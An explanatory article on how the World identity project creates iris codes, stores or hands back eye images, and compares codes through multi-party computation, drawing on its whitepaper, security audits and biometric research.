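# How World protects iris data: iris codes, multi-party computation and personal custody

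## How an eye scan becomes an iris code, and what the code reveals

World is an identity and cryptocurrency project that aims to give every person exactly one digital credential. Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania founded Tools for Humanity, which develops the project's devices and software, in 2019. The project launched publicly as Worldcoin in July 2023 and changed its name to World in October 2024. A separate legal body, the World Foundation, supports the project. To register, a person visits an Orb, a chrome sphere that photographs the face and both eyes. Anyone who passes the check receives a World ID, a credential for showing a website or app that its holder is a unique human. In many countries, new registrants also receive some WLD, the project's token, which gives people a reason to try registering twice.

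Catching someone who tries to register twice is harder than unlocking a phone, which only compares a face with the one its owner enrolled. World does not require a name or an identity document that it could use to look people up, so it must compare each newcomer's eyes with those of everyone already registered, nearly 18 million people by spring 2026. This comparison, called the uniqueness check, requires the project to keep a lasting record of every registered eye in a form that still allows comparison. Much of the argument about World's privacy concerns that record.

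### From photograph to bits

World's method is based on one that John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published in 1993. World has released its own version as open-source software. In the Orb, the software checks that the images are genuine before it analyses the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin makes core components of iris biometric imaging software open source*. World described the analysis in its 2023 whitepaper, which WorldDAO's *Biometrics* reproduces.

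The software first locates the iris. A neural network labels every pixel of the infrared image, and the *Iris Semantic Segmentation Model Card* lists the classes as eyeball, iris, pupil and eyelashes. Marking the eyelashes in one training image takes a person 20 to 80 minutes, compared with about four minutes for the outlines of the eye, so Tools for Humanity separated the two tasks in the design the whitepaper describes. The software rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris.

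Next it unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle. One side of the rectangle runs around the pupil, and the other runs from the pupil's edge out to the white of the eye. Stretching every iris to the same rectangle removes differences caused by distance from the camera and pupil size. It uses the line between the two pupils to determine the eye's orientation and correct for a tilted head.

The software then passes Gabor filters over the rectangle. A Gabor filter is a small patch of wave that fades out towards its edges, and it responds strongly where the texture beneath it has stripes of about the same width and direction. Each filter has two parts, one sensitive to lines and the other to edges. The software records the sign of each part's response as 1 or 0, so each filter produces two bits at each point of a grid. It discards the strength of the response because that varies with lighting,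 contrast and camera settings.

World uses two filters, which makes four bits per point. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of the iris code as 12,800 bits, so the grid must have 3,200 points. Bloemen and Gillespie's team, from the World Foundation and two cryptography firms, designed the system that later split the codes among several computers. With each code, the Orb produces a mask, a second string that marks which bits are reliable and which an eyelid or eyelash has spoiled.

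### The matching rule

Two photographs of one eye never give exactly the same code. Some filter responses lie so close to zero that a little blur or noise flips their sign. World therefore measures how far apart two codes are, using the Hamming distance, here the share of differing bits among those that both masks mark as reliable:

distance = (jointly reliable positions that differ) ÷ (jointly reliable positions)

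An example with eight bits instead of 12,800:

| | Code | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| First eye image | 10110010 | 11111011 |
| Second eye image | 10010110 | 11110111 |
| Combined | differ at positions 3 and 6 | 11110011 |

The combined mask leaves six usable positions. The codes differ at positions 3 and 6, but the first mask rules out position 6, so only one of the six usable bits differs and the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. Six bits are too few for this to prove anything, because two random six-bit strings have a 7 in 64 chance of being at least this close.

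The comparison is meaningful because the codes are long. In his *Quick Primer*, Daugman treats matching positions in the codes of two unrelated irises as pairs of coin tosses, which disagree about half the time. The tosses are not fully independent, since neighbouring patches of iris resemble each other. Daugman estimated from 9.1 million comparisons that his own, shorter codes behaved like 249 independent tosses, which is still enough to make a chance resemblance very rare.

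Two iris codes match if the distance between them is below a fixed threshold. According to World's whitepaper, the distance between two images of the same eye is generally below 0.3, and the probability that two different eyes fall below 0.38 is 1.6 in 10 million. The whitepaper places the threshold "in between" without giving a number. Bloemen and colleagues make it a parameter of their algorithm. Lowering the threshold lets more repeat registrants through but turns away fewer honest newcomers.

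The software also tries each new code in 31 slightly different rotations for both eyes, in case the head was tilted. Checking one newcomer against 18 million people therefore takes about 1.1 billion code comparisons. Taking the best match from several rotations also makes strangers' codes look more alike, lowering the average distance between them from 0.5 to 0.45.

At this scale, the risk of wrongly rejecting a newcomer depends heavily on how the system combines the results from the two eyes. If p is the chance that two strangers match, a newcomer facing N registered people is wrongly rejected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a match on either eye is enough, at the 0.38 figure a newcomer could expect almost six false matches among 18 million people, and practically nobody new could register. If both eyes must match, and the two eyes are independent, p falls to the square of the single-eye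 figure, roughly 1 in 40 trillion. The next newcomer's risk of wrongful rejection is then about 1 in 2 million.

World publishes the same false match rate, one in 40 trillion. The whitepaper does not derive this figure, but the agreement suggests that it assumes independent eyes and a threshold near 0.38. The whitepaper concludes that enrolling billions of people requires the both-eyes rule. Bloemen and colleagues instead describe the second eye as protection against missed repeats, and model it by running the check again for that eye. Taken literally, this is the either-eye rule, which by World's own analysis would break down after a few million users. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the deployed threshold is much stricter than 0.38 or the 2024 description is a simplification.

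### How well the codes work

World's published tests are small relative to these claims. For its whitepaper, World compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 project contributors and paid participants, and the software classified every pair correctly. The typical distance was 0.08 between images from the same session and about 0.2 between images from different sessions, often weeks apart. A second test, in World's *IRIS Performance Card*, used Orb images of 98 people. The software missed fewer than 1 in 10,000 genuine matches at a setting that allowed one false match per million comparisons. Even if all 2.5 million pairs in the first test had been independent comparisons of different people, finding no errors would show only that the false match rate is probably below about one in a million. The figure of 1 in 40 trillion is an extrapolation, and World wrote that it needed larger and more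 diverse data.

Evidence for the underlying method is broader. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman compared 632,500 iris images of people of 152 nationalities, taken from a border-control programme in the United Arab Emirates. He found fewer than one false match in 200 billion comparisons at reasonable thresholds.

*Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026) reports an outside test of World's open-source software against seven other systems on eight public image collections. The software was very accurate on the images it could process. On CASIA-Iris-Thousand, which has 20,000 images of 1,000 people, its equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 0.57%. But it failed to process 12% of that collection and 67% of Q-FIRE, a collection that deliberately varies focus, lighting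 and gaze. When the researchers counted those failures as missed matches, the error rates rose to 11% and 49%. VeriEye, a commercial system, failed to process 2% and 8% of the same two collections.

These results are limited evidence about the Orb because the images came from other cameras, mostly of lower resolution, and an Orb can photograph a visitor again. Strict rejection is a sensible choice for a system that must avoid false matches, but it probably disadvantages people whose eyes are hard to photograph. They may need repeated attempts or may fail to register at all.

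### Why a code is not a hash

The iris code is not a cryptographic hash, though press coverage has often described it as a "hashed" version of the iris. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string that looks random, and changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output. Websites store hashes of passwords so that they can check that a password is identical to the original without keeping the password itself. Two photographs of the same eye differ slightly, so hashing them would produce unrelated strings and the uniqueness check would fail. World makes this point in the part of its whitepaper that appears as WorldDAO's *Privacy*.

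An iris code has to give similar eyes similar codes. In one of World's demonstrations, noise heavy enough to hide the visible texture changed the code by less than 0.2. The same robustness makes the code an identifier. Anyone who has the codes, a good infrared picture of someone's iris and compatible software can compute a new code from the picture and search for the closest match, without turning any code back into an image of an eye.

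The cryptographer Matthew Green called the codes a fuzzy "hash" in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, an August 2023 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. He had expected the project to be an excuse for building a valuable biometric database, and after several hours with the documentation and some of the code, he was about 40% confident in that theory. He argued that registrants face few direct threats as long as World uses the codes only to detect repeat registrations. But he worried that the company might later be tempted to use iris scans to restore access for people who lose their cryptocurrency keys, in which case a thief with stolen iris data could take their money. He also thought the company might start identifying borrowers who lack official papers, or might lose the data.

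Molly White, a writer and critic of the cryptocurrency industry, was harsher in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*. She pointed out that the project had once called the code an "IrisHash" and had since removed most references to hashing from its website. She argued that a code unique to each person is sensitive data, and noted that nobody can reset an iris like a password. She also relayed a question from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, about whether the code might reflect a person's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions.

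World bases its replies on what the code leaves out. The filters discard the strength of each response, so some information is permanently lost, and World captioned a sample code in the whitepaper as "the anonymized iris texture". WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* records that World also kept the codes separate from users' profile data and wallet addresses. World accepted that, given the same filter settings, someone could generate an image that yields the same code, but wrote that such an image would look different from the real eye.

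### Rebuilding an eye from its code

The newest relevant attack doesn't require access to a stored code. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) submitted made-up templates (the general term for stored biometric codes) to a recognition system and observed only whether it accepted or rejected them. From those results they recovered the hidden template, and from the template a face image that passed the system more than 98% of the time. They attacked face recognition, not iris recognition, but argue that the method works against any protection that preserves recognition accuracy. To use it against World, an attacker would need a way to submit many invented codes, and codes normally come only from Orbs.

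The survey *Reversing the Irreversible* (Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, 2024) describes earlier attacks that rebuilt irises to fool recognition systems. One attack, tested on 132 people, used knowledge of how the system computes its codes. More than 96% of its rebuilt irises passed at a setting that admits 0.1% of strangers. Another, tested on 210 people, used similarity scores and succeeded 94% of the time at a setting that admits 0.01% of strangers.

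Ahmad, Geiger and Fuller (2020), in *Resist*, trained a neural network for the same task, reconstructing iris images from their codes. The training data paired images with codes from a Gabor-filter system much like Daugman's. They trained a second network to distinguish the reconstructions from real irises, which pushed the first towards realistic texture. When they fed the reconstructions back into the recognition system, the closest stored iris belonged to the right person 97.1% of the time, against 97.9% for genuine images. The attack worked less well on two other image collections, where the trained network recovered the general shape of the iris but not its fine texture.

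World's reply is therefore accurate but narrow, because a rebuilt image can be useful without looking like the original, as long as it matches. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally likewise note that reconstruction is often good enough for misuse. Differing filter settings also give limited protection, since World has published its software (the Orb runs a tuned version) and the network of Ahmad and colleagues learned from examples without access to the settings. A better defence against fraud at the Orb is its check for a living person, which a printed iris should fail. That check gives no protection if an attacker presents someone's rebuilt iris to a different system. None of these experiments used World's own codes, so the success rate against them is unknown.

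### Sex and ancestry

The evidence on Buterin's question is less direct. *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (2025) surveys methods for telling a person's sex from iris images. An iris code keeps only part of the information in an image, so success with images does not show how much information about sex the code retains.

Ancestry leaves a statistical trace in a large set of iris codes. In *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness*, Daugman, Downing and colleagues (2023) made more than 1.3 million comparisons between the codes of irises photographed at two Nigerian universities. They found less random variation than in Chinese and American collections, because a thick layer of pigment cells gives the Nigerian irises coarser features. A very small change in the matching threshold would restore the same resistance to false matches. The study tested accuracy and did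 not try to sort individuals by origin. Bloemen and colleagues, two of them from the World Foundation, list discrimination against particular ethnic groups among the ways the holder of such a database could misuse it.

### The database before May 2024

World protects the everyday use of a World ID separately, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof lets a website confirm that the user is among the registered people without revealing which one. It does not involve the iris codes, which the uniqueness check still needs.

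Until May 2024, those codes were stored in one central database. According to World's description in WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, the Orb computed each code and sent it to a server, where Tools for Humanity compared it with all earlier ones. World stated that it stored the codes encrypted and would keep them permanently, even if a user asked for deletion. Such encryption protects the codes if a disk is stolen, but not from the operator, whose server had to read them to compare them. According to Green, the company also stored the public half of the person's World ID credential with each code, and possibly a phone number or email address if the person had given one. An insider, an intruder or an authority with a court order could in principle have obtained the whole collection from a single company. World then moved to a system that splits each code among several parties, and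 Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reported that World had deleted the old collection.

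## What happens to the images: deletion, optional storage and personal custody

The uniqueness check compares iris codes, so World does not need a person's photographs for this check once the Orb has computed the code. Engineers can still use the photographs to train recognition software, a later version of the software can compute a new code from them, and a stored face photograph can help show that the person using a World ID is the one who registered it.

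### Default deletion and Data Custody

Until March 2024, people registering at an Orb could choose whether the project kept their images, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* (2024). By default, the Orb deleted the images after the check. People who chose "Data Custody" let the project keep encrypted images in its own data stores.

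World presented Data Custody as a voluntary way to help improve the system. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, the device could store contributed images on an encrypted 250-gigabyte drive. The Orb encrypted the images with a public key and did not hold the private key needed to decrypt them, so a thief who opened a stolen Orb could not have read them. The encryption did not protect the images from the project itself, which had to decrypt them to use them.

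World announced the end of Data Custody on 22 March 2024, when about 4.5 million people had signed up. In Worldcoin's announcement, *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits*, World promised to stop offering the option at Orb visits but did not commit to deleting the images it already held. Contributors could request deletion through the app. It is less clear what happened to images from the early field tests. WorldDAO's account of the Orb mentions a year of small-scale testing but gives no date by which the project deleted those images.

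### How personal custody works

Under the new arrangement, called personal custody, the Orb sends the data to the user's phone. Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 25 July, lists the data as the face and eye images, the iris code and the secret shares (the random-looking pieces into which the Orb splits the code). Anyone who managed to open all the data would have the complete iris code and the images.

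World's 2024 announcement sets out the process:

1. The phone generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to World's server.
2. The server generates further keys for data that needs a second layer of encryption, and passes the public keys to the Orb.
3. The Orb takes the pictures and carries out the check.
4. The Orb encrypts the data packages, signs them to show where they came from, and sends them to the server.
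5. The phone downloads the packages, and the server deletes its copies.

World's descriptions differ on when the Orb deletes its own copy. In the announcement, the Orb deletes the images once it has sent the packages to the server. According to WorldDAO, the Orb and the server both delete their copies after the phone has downloaded the packages. The difference would matter if a download failed, because the Orb could resend the data only if it still had a copy. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), version 1.2, says the Orb keeps the data for "the seconds required" and permanently deletes it after verification. The policy lists no exceptions.

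World states that its server cannot decrypt the packages, which is true if the Orb used the phone's own key. But the Orb receives that key through the server, and neither description explains how the Orb checks it. A dishonest server could substitute its own key and read whatever the Orb encrypted with it. The phone could guard against this by including a fingerprint of its key in the QR code it shows to the Orb. World's assurance that the data stays safe even from a malicious actor depends on such a check.

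The second layer of encryption is meant to protect the data if someone compromises the phone. World does not specify who keeps the private keys for this layer, but the server generates them, so it presumably stores them too. In that case, neither a thief with the phone nor the owner could open the doubly encrypted files without the server's keys, so the owner would not have full custody of those files.

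### Face authentication

The main everyday use of the package is face authentication. The user takes a selfie, and the app compares it on the phone with the signed face images from the Orb. A match indicates that the person holding the phone is the person who registered, which makes a World ID harder to sell or lend. Biometric Update's *World's latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny orb* reported that World also uses this comparison in Deep Face, a tool for confirming that the other person in a conversation is a human and not a deepfake.

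Face authentication works only for people who hold their own face data. WorldDAO's *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale*, written before the feature existed, gave this as a reason to introduce self-custody quickly. Anyone who had registered under default deletion had no Orb photograph to compare with a selfie, and would presumably have to visit an Orb again to get one.

Personal custody is a clear improvement on Data Custody because an intruder would have to attack phones individually instead of stealing everyone's images from one place. It compares less favourably with the old default of deletion, which left no copy of the images and so removed most of the privacy risk. Personal custody creates a lasting copy, which users can delete only by giving up face authentication.

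In World's whitepaper, WorldDAO justifies building the Orb by arguing that most of the world's smartphones lack the hardware needed to verify that their software is intact. Smartphones now store the images, so this weakness is also a reason to worry about the copies kept there. It also limits face authentication as a defence against fraud, since a dishonest owner may be able to feed the app a false selfie or alter the comparison.

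### Lost, stolen and compromised phones

If someone loses their phone and has no backup, they lose the package, because according to World nobody else has a copy. WorldDAO describes a way to prove ownership of a World ID by returning to an Orb, but this requires a QR code from the wallet that holds the World ID, so the scan does not replace a lost wallet.

World App offers an optional backup. Tools for Humanity's *Backup Structure & Sync* lists the personal custody packages among the backup's contents, along with the main secret key from which the app derives other keys. Encrypted copies of the images can therefore leave the phone. Nethermind, an outside company, runs the service that stores them. Tools for Humanity says in *Components & Parties* that it has no access to the live system.

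The app encrypts the backup with a randomly generated key pair. It then encrypts the private key separately with each sign-in method the user has chosen, such as a passkey or an account with a login provider, and deletes the unencrypted version. On a new phone, the user can decrypt the key, and then the backup, with any one of these methods. For people who use a login provider, another company, Turnkey, holds the necessary secret in protected hardware designed to keep Turnkey from reading it. Someone who broke into Nethermind's storage would find only encrypted files and some descriptive data.

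This division of trust is sensible, but Tools for Humanity's *Introduction to Backup* acknowledges gaps. The design does not defend against an attacker who takes over the user's passkey or login provider, malware that reads the data after recovery, or someone who forces the user to unlock it. Users currently cannot replace the long-lived keys. The service also brings back a central store of images, though it is encrypted and holds data only for people who choose a backup.

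According to the privacy policy, face authentication data stays on the phone until the user removes it or deletes the app. Tools for Humanity describes a separate procedure for the backup, in which removing the last sign-in method or deleting the account clears the data at Nethermind, at Turnkey and on the phone. Deleting only the app presumably leaves the backup in place.

### Images that users still share

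The retention policy states that Tools for Humanity "does not retain the data" from an Orb check. That is the ordinary case, but the July 2026 privacy policy also lets users share their Orb images and face authentication photographs to train the company's models. The company deletes these donated images automatically after an account has been inactive for 24 months.

A separate research programme collects more data. Depending on the project, Tools for Humanity asks volunteers for selfies, passport photographs, childhood photographs or a video of their Orb check. Its *Privacy Notice*, an earlier version of the programme's terms, describes storing the data on a secure server and labelling it by perceived gender, age range and skin colour so that the company could train its networks on a balanced sample.

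World therefore still stores volunteers' images centrally. In 2024 it changed when people make that choice, explaining that they should be able to learn about the project before deciding whether to share their data. This is an improvement, because someone standing at an Orb, perhaps attracted by free tokens, would find it hard to consider what a company might do with pictures of their eyes.

### What outsiders can verify about the Orb

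Tiago Sada, head of product, engineering and design at Tools for Humanity, told The Block that users had previously needed to trust the company "partially" and no longer had to. His claim is more true of the copy on the phone than of the Orb, which handles the images before encrypting them. A modified Orb could keep a copy or send it elsewhere without the user noticing.

The main published evidence about the Orb's behaviour comes from the security firm Trail of Bits, which Tools for Humanity hired for a review. Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap (2024), in *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*, examined version 3.0.10 of the software over three weeks in August 2023. They had the source code and two test Orbs, and they tested four privacy claims:

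| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| By default, the Orb saves no personal data and sends out none except the iris code | They found no violation, but a later change of settings could let data reach the disk |
| With Data Custody, the Orb stores images only in a form that it cannot decrypt | The code supported this, and the production software did not contain the private key |
| The Orb receives nothing from the phone except the QR code | They found no violation, though the scanner also accepted other kinds of barcode |
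| The Orb does not store the iris code and sends it only once, over a protected connection | They found no violation, and the production software had its option for logging codes switched off |

The reviewers reported 12 problems, but none that an attacker could directly exploit to break these claims. The most serious was in ZBar, the software library that read the QR codes. The reviewers fed it large numbers of malformed images and found memory errors. An attacker might have used one of these errors to help take control of an Orb by showing it a specially made barcode, although the reviewers did not try this. Tools for Humanity replaced the library.

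Another finding concerned software updates. The Orb did not verify the signature on the list of components it downloaded, because the developers had disabled that check in the code and left a note to enable it later. The reviewers rated the problem as minor because the note showed that the developers planned to turn the check on. They added that another safeguard should block a malicious update, but they did not test how well it worked. Tools for Humanity added the missing check. By December 2023 it had fully resolved seven of the 12 problems, partly resolved three and left two, according to the item-by-item list in the review. (The review's summary gives five, five and two.)

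The results are good evidence that the developers' software did what they claimed, but much weaker evidence about the Orbs in public use. The reviewers agreed with the company that they would not try to prove the claims definitively or establish what software those Orbs were running. They also excluded the server software, the hardware, the start-up software, the chip that signs the data and attacks by employees. They assumed good intentions and did not look for hidden malware on the test devices.

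ID Tech's *Worldcoin's Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports* noted that the version reviewed, from July 2023, might already have been out of date when the review appeared. The review also came before personal custody, so it does not cover the software that now packages images and sends them to phones.

World published core parts of the Orb's software in March 2024, including the code for capturing images and transferring them to the app. Specialists can inspect this code for errors or hidden copying, but it doesn't show what a particular Orb is running. A secure chip in the Orb signs each iris code so that World's servers can reject data from a fake device. This protects World from dishonest visitors but doesn't help visitors check the Orb itself. Unless they can check what software an Orb is running, users have to trust that it deletes their images. For such a check, outsiders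 would need to be able to build the same software from the public code, and the hardware would have to produce a signed record of what it was running that users could compare with that build.

### Recomputing iris codes on the phone

Personal custody makes it harder for World to update iris codes. If the project improves the software that computes them, it needs new codes from people who have already registered, but it no longer has their images. Tools for Humanity commissioned a system that would let each phone compute the new code from its stored images, so that millions of people would not have to return to an Orb.

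A phone's owner could submit an invented code to register twice, so World uses a zero-knowledge proof to check the code the phone sends. The Orb first makes a commitment to each image, a value that hides the image but ties the phone to it. The phone then runs the new software on the image and produces a proof that the code is the correct result for the committed image. World's server checks the proof without seeing the image.

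In the first version, the server still received the new iris code. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) reports a critical flaw in that version. The server did not check that a proof was complete, so a dishonest user could leave out parts of it. It also did not distinguish proofs for the left and right eyes, so a user could submit the same eye twice. Least Authority is a security company in Berlin, and Tools for Humanity paid for the audit.

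A second component also hides the code. The phone splits the code into three shares and sends one to each of three servers, with a proof that it made the share correctly. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025), completed on 7 March, found nine problems in this component and rated six critical.

One critical error produced wrong shares even for honest users. The system represents each position in the iris code as 1 or −1, or as 0 if the mask marks it as unreliable. The shares use arithmetic that restarts at 0 after 65,535, so −1 should become 65,535. The proof software's arithmetic restarted after a much larger number, and in the auditors' worked example −1 became 0 in some of the shares. Nearly every iris code contains a −1, so the error would have affected nearly everyone.

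Another flaw would have let people register repeatedly. The phone disguises the iris code by combining it with random numbers, but the proof software set no upper limit on those numbers. Someone could choose numbers so large that the calculation overflowed and gave incorrect shares. By choosing different numbers each time, they could make the same eyes look like a new person's. The servers also didn't check that the three shares used the same random numbers, or that the code in the shares was the one the phone had just proved genuine, and either omission would have defeated the uniqueness check.

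The developers fixed all nine problems, and Least Authority confirmed the fixes. Two of its four further suggestions remained open. Least Authority had advised against splitting the same code again with fresh random numbers, because repeated samples could make other attacks easier. The developers replied that following this advice would require changes beyond the project's scope.

The other open suggestion concerned statistical attacks. Iris codes use only three values, and the auditors worried that a dishonest server could use patterns in its share to guess the random numbers and then parts of the code. They found no working attack and called their analysis preliminary. If the random numbers are evenly distributed, independent and used only once, a single share reveals nothing about the code, whatever patterns the code contains. An attack would therefore need faulty random numbers or information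 about another server's share. Faulty random numbers are a realistic possibility, because one of the nine problems was that the software reused existing values instead of fresh ones. The developers left the design unchanged, citing earlier decisions and performance.

Least Authority also found that important parts of the proof-checking software were unfinished, and recommended another full audit once they were complete and connected to World's system. The July 2026 privacy policy still describes the Orb as the device that computes the iris code and its shares, and does not mention recomputation on the phone. This suggests that the feature was not yet part of ordinary registration, but does not show whether World has used it to upgrade existing users.

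## How split iris codes are compared without being reassembled

Since May 2024, World has relied on multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that let several computers calculate a result from data none of them can read. The Orb splits each iris code into secret shares and sends one to each node, a party that stores shares and takes part in the calculation. The nodes exchange messages to check whether a newcomer's code resembles a registered one, without ever reassembling a code.

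### Splitting and multiplying numbers

World's three-node system uses a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The example below shows it with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 23 becomes 6.

To split the secret 5, the Orb picks a random number, here 9, and draws a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 9 with each step. Node 1 receives the height after one step, node 2 after two steps and node 3 after three. The Orb splits the secret 4 in the same way, with 3 as the random number.

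| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 5 | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Share of 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Product of the node's two shares | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Two points determine a line, so any two nodes can recover a secret. Nodes 1 and 2, for example, compute 2·14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. A single node learns nothing from its share. Node 1's share of 14 fits the secret 5 with slope 9, but it fits the secret 6 with slope 8 equally well, and so on for all 17 possible secrets, so more computing power does not help. The Worldcoin Foundation (2024) advertised this property as "Perfect Secrecy" when it launched its first MPC system, but the term applies only to a single stored share, not to what the nodes reveal during a comparison or to the ordinary encryption that protects shares on their way from the Orb.

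The nodes can also multiply two secrets without recovering either. Each node multiplies its own two shares, which gives the bottom row of the table. The product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so multiplication needs all three nodes even though two are enough to recover a secret. The nodes combine their results as 3·13 − 3·9 + 8 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17, the same as 5·4 modulo 17.

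If the nodes need the sum of thousands of products, each can first add up its own results. The totals still lie on a parabola, so each node contributes only one number at the end.

### Turning a comparison into a sign

The protocol of Bloemen and colleagues therefore rewrites the comparison of two iris codes as a sum of products. It replaces each reliable 1 in a code with −1, each reliable 0 with +1, and each unreliable bit with 0. Multiplying two codes position by position then gives +1 where they agree, −1 where they differ, and 0 where either mask excludes the bit. The sum of these products, called the dot product, equals the number of usable bits minus twice the number that differ. In the earlier eight-bit example, with six usable bits and one difference, it is 6 − 2·1 = 4.

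If t is the threshold, the matching rule becomes:

dot product > (1 − 2t) × usable bits

With an illustrative threshold of 0.38, the right-hand side is 0.24·6 = 1.44. The dot product of 4 is larger, so the two codes match. The nodes subtract the dot product from the right-hand side and only need to determine whether the result is negative.

The real system works modulo 65,536, where every negative number has 1 as its leading binary digit, so the nodes need that digit to find the sign. Each node holds only part of the number, and they can't just add the leading digits of their parts, because carries from the lower digits can change the result. They therefore split their parts into shares of single bits and add those shares in binary, which takes many rounds of messages.

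If the masks are also secret, the number of usable bits is a second dot product that must stay hidden from every node. The nodes then approximate 1 − 2t with a fraction and switch to 32-bit arithmetic, because the larger numbers could otherwise wrap around and give the wrong sign.

### Why the nodes exchange so little data

With the dot product, each node sends one 16-bit number per registered code, or 2 MB per million codes. If the nodes instead held shares of single bits, they could find the differing positions without any messages, but counting them would require a long series of logical operations, each with its own message. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) puts the number of operations at about 25,000 for one pair of codes. At one bit per operation, a million registered codes would require roughly 3 GB of messages.

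The 2 MB covers only the distance calculation. TACEO, an Austrian cryptography firm that helped design the protocol, measured 2.55 MB for a complete check against 100,000 codes with secret masks, or about 25 MB per million codes. Most of that traffic comes from finding the signs.

This saving requires more storage. Each position of a code becomes a 16-bit number, so a 1,600-byte code takes up 25,600 bytes at every node, not counting the mask.

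Shamir's scheme also needs an adjustment to work modulo 65,536. Computers handle this arithmetic quickly, and it makes the sign easy to define, but it does not always allow division by 2. Doubling either 1 or 32,769 gives 2, so dividing 2 by 2 has two possible answers. Nodes 1 and 3 are two steps apart on the line, so they would have to divide by 2 to recover a secret. The problem does not arise modulo 17, because 17 is prime.

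Bloemen and colleagues solve this with a Galois ring, a number system whose elements are pairs of ordinary numbers with a special rule for multiplication. It has four points for which the necessary divisions always work, one for the secret and three for the nodes. The designers put two positions of the iris code into each pair and chose the multiplication rule so that one number in each product is the sum they need. The nodes skip the other number, and the adjustment adds almost no work during the search.

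### What each version reveals

World has changed the system several times since its launch, and the versions differ in what they reveal beyond the final answer.

| Version | Kept secret | Still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes (May 2024) | Iris codes | Masks, and the newcomer's distance from registered codes |
| Three-node code (audited in 2024) | Codes, masks and distances | Probably which registered code matched |
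| AMPC (2025) | Codes, masks and distances | Match or no match, possibly for each registered code |
| Graph search (added to the code from 2024) | Codes, masks and exact distances | Probably which registered codes resemble one another |

Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024) covers an unfinished version of the two-node design. The masks mainly record eyelids and eyelashes, so they are much less sensitive than the codes.

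The distances were a more serious leak. World later acknowledged that this version had used them in readable form, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). Each distance from a known code gives one equation about the newcomer's code. Someone who saw the distances and already had about 12,800 sufficiently varied codes, for instance from a copy of the old central database, could in principle use these equations to recover the newcomer's code. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

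Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) describes the move to three nodes and secret masks. World also used MPC to convert the existing shares, so it did not have to reassemble the codes. Such a conversion is possible because each old node can split its own share into new ones, and each new node can add up those it receives.

The same audit found that the code left out a privacy step from the published protocol. In that step, the nodes merge the results for all registered codes into a single bit, which is 1 if there was any match. Without it, whoever combines the results can see which entry matched. This links a returning person's new visit to their earlier registration, but it doesn't affect newcomers, who match nobody.

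World may have revealed the entry because a system that requires both eyes to match the same person must combine the results for that person's two eyes before merging results across people. But the nodes could also do this on secret shares, without revealing the entry.

It is unclear whether World has since added the merging step. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Third Review) Security Audit Report* (2025) covers support for both eyes but does not mention merging. World's announcement of AMPC says the system reveals only whether the user is "a match or not". That could mean one answer for the whole database or a separate answer for each registered code, and only a single answer would hide which entry matched.

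### Searching without checking everyone

The protocol compares a newcomer's iris code with every registered code, even after finding a match, because stopping early would reveal where the match was. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. To avoid this growth, Inversed Tech, the other cryptography firm behind the 2024 protocol, designed a search based on the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) method.

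HNSW links each registered code to some of the codes most similar to it, forming a graph with several layers. A search starts in the top layer, which contains only a few codes. It moves repeatedly to the linked code closest to the new user's, then continues in the layer below, which contains more codes. At the bottom layer, it produces a short list of candidates to test against the threshold. The number of steps grows logarithmically with the number of users, so each tenfold increase in users adds roughly the same number of steps.

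Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a design that combines the two approaches. New registrations spend one or two days in a small database that the nodes search completely, then move into the graph. The nodes run a separate search for each rotation of the newcomer's code but store only the unrotated version. When someone requests deletion, the nodes immediately delete the code's data and its outgoing links, and a background process later removes the links pointing to it.

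The graph search can miss a match that a full comparison would find, because it may follow a path that leads away from the matching code. The specification describes this as an error rate that the operators can control, but each missed match could let someone register twice.

The method probably also reveals more to the nodes. They choose each step by which of two codes is closer and follow links in the graph, so the comparison results and the graph must be visible to them. Any two strangers' codes differ by nearly the same amount, so most links reflect chance resemblance and reveal little about anyone. But the links could show patterns across groups, since codes contain some statistical information about ancestry, and someone who knew a few codes could make guesses about the codes linked to them.

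The third audit found that the code already included the graph search, which worked on secret codes and masks. *Biometric security at any scale*, Inversed Tech's case study of its work in 2024 and 2025, described the rollout as still under way.

### How fast the full comparison is

For their main benchmark, Bloemen and colleagues used three machines, one per node, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. They compared 1,984 iris codes with a database of 4,194,304 in 1.94 seconds, a rate of 4.29 billion comparisons per second. The dot products took only 0.37 seconds, and finding the signs took the rest.

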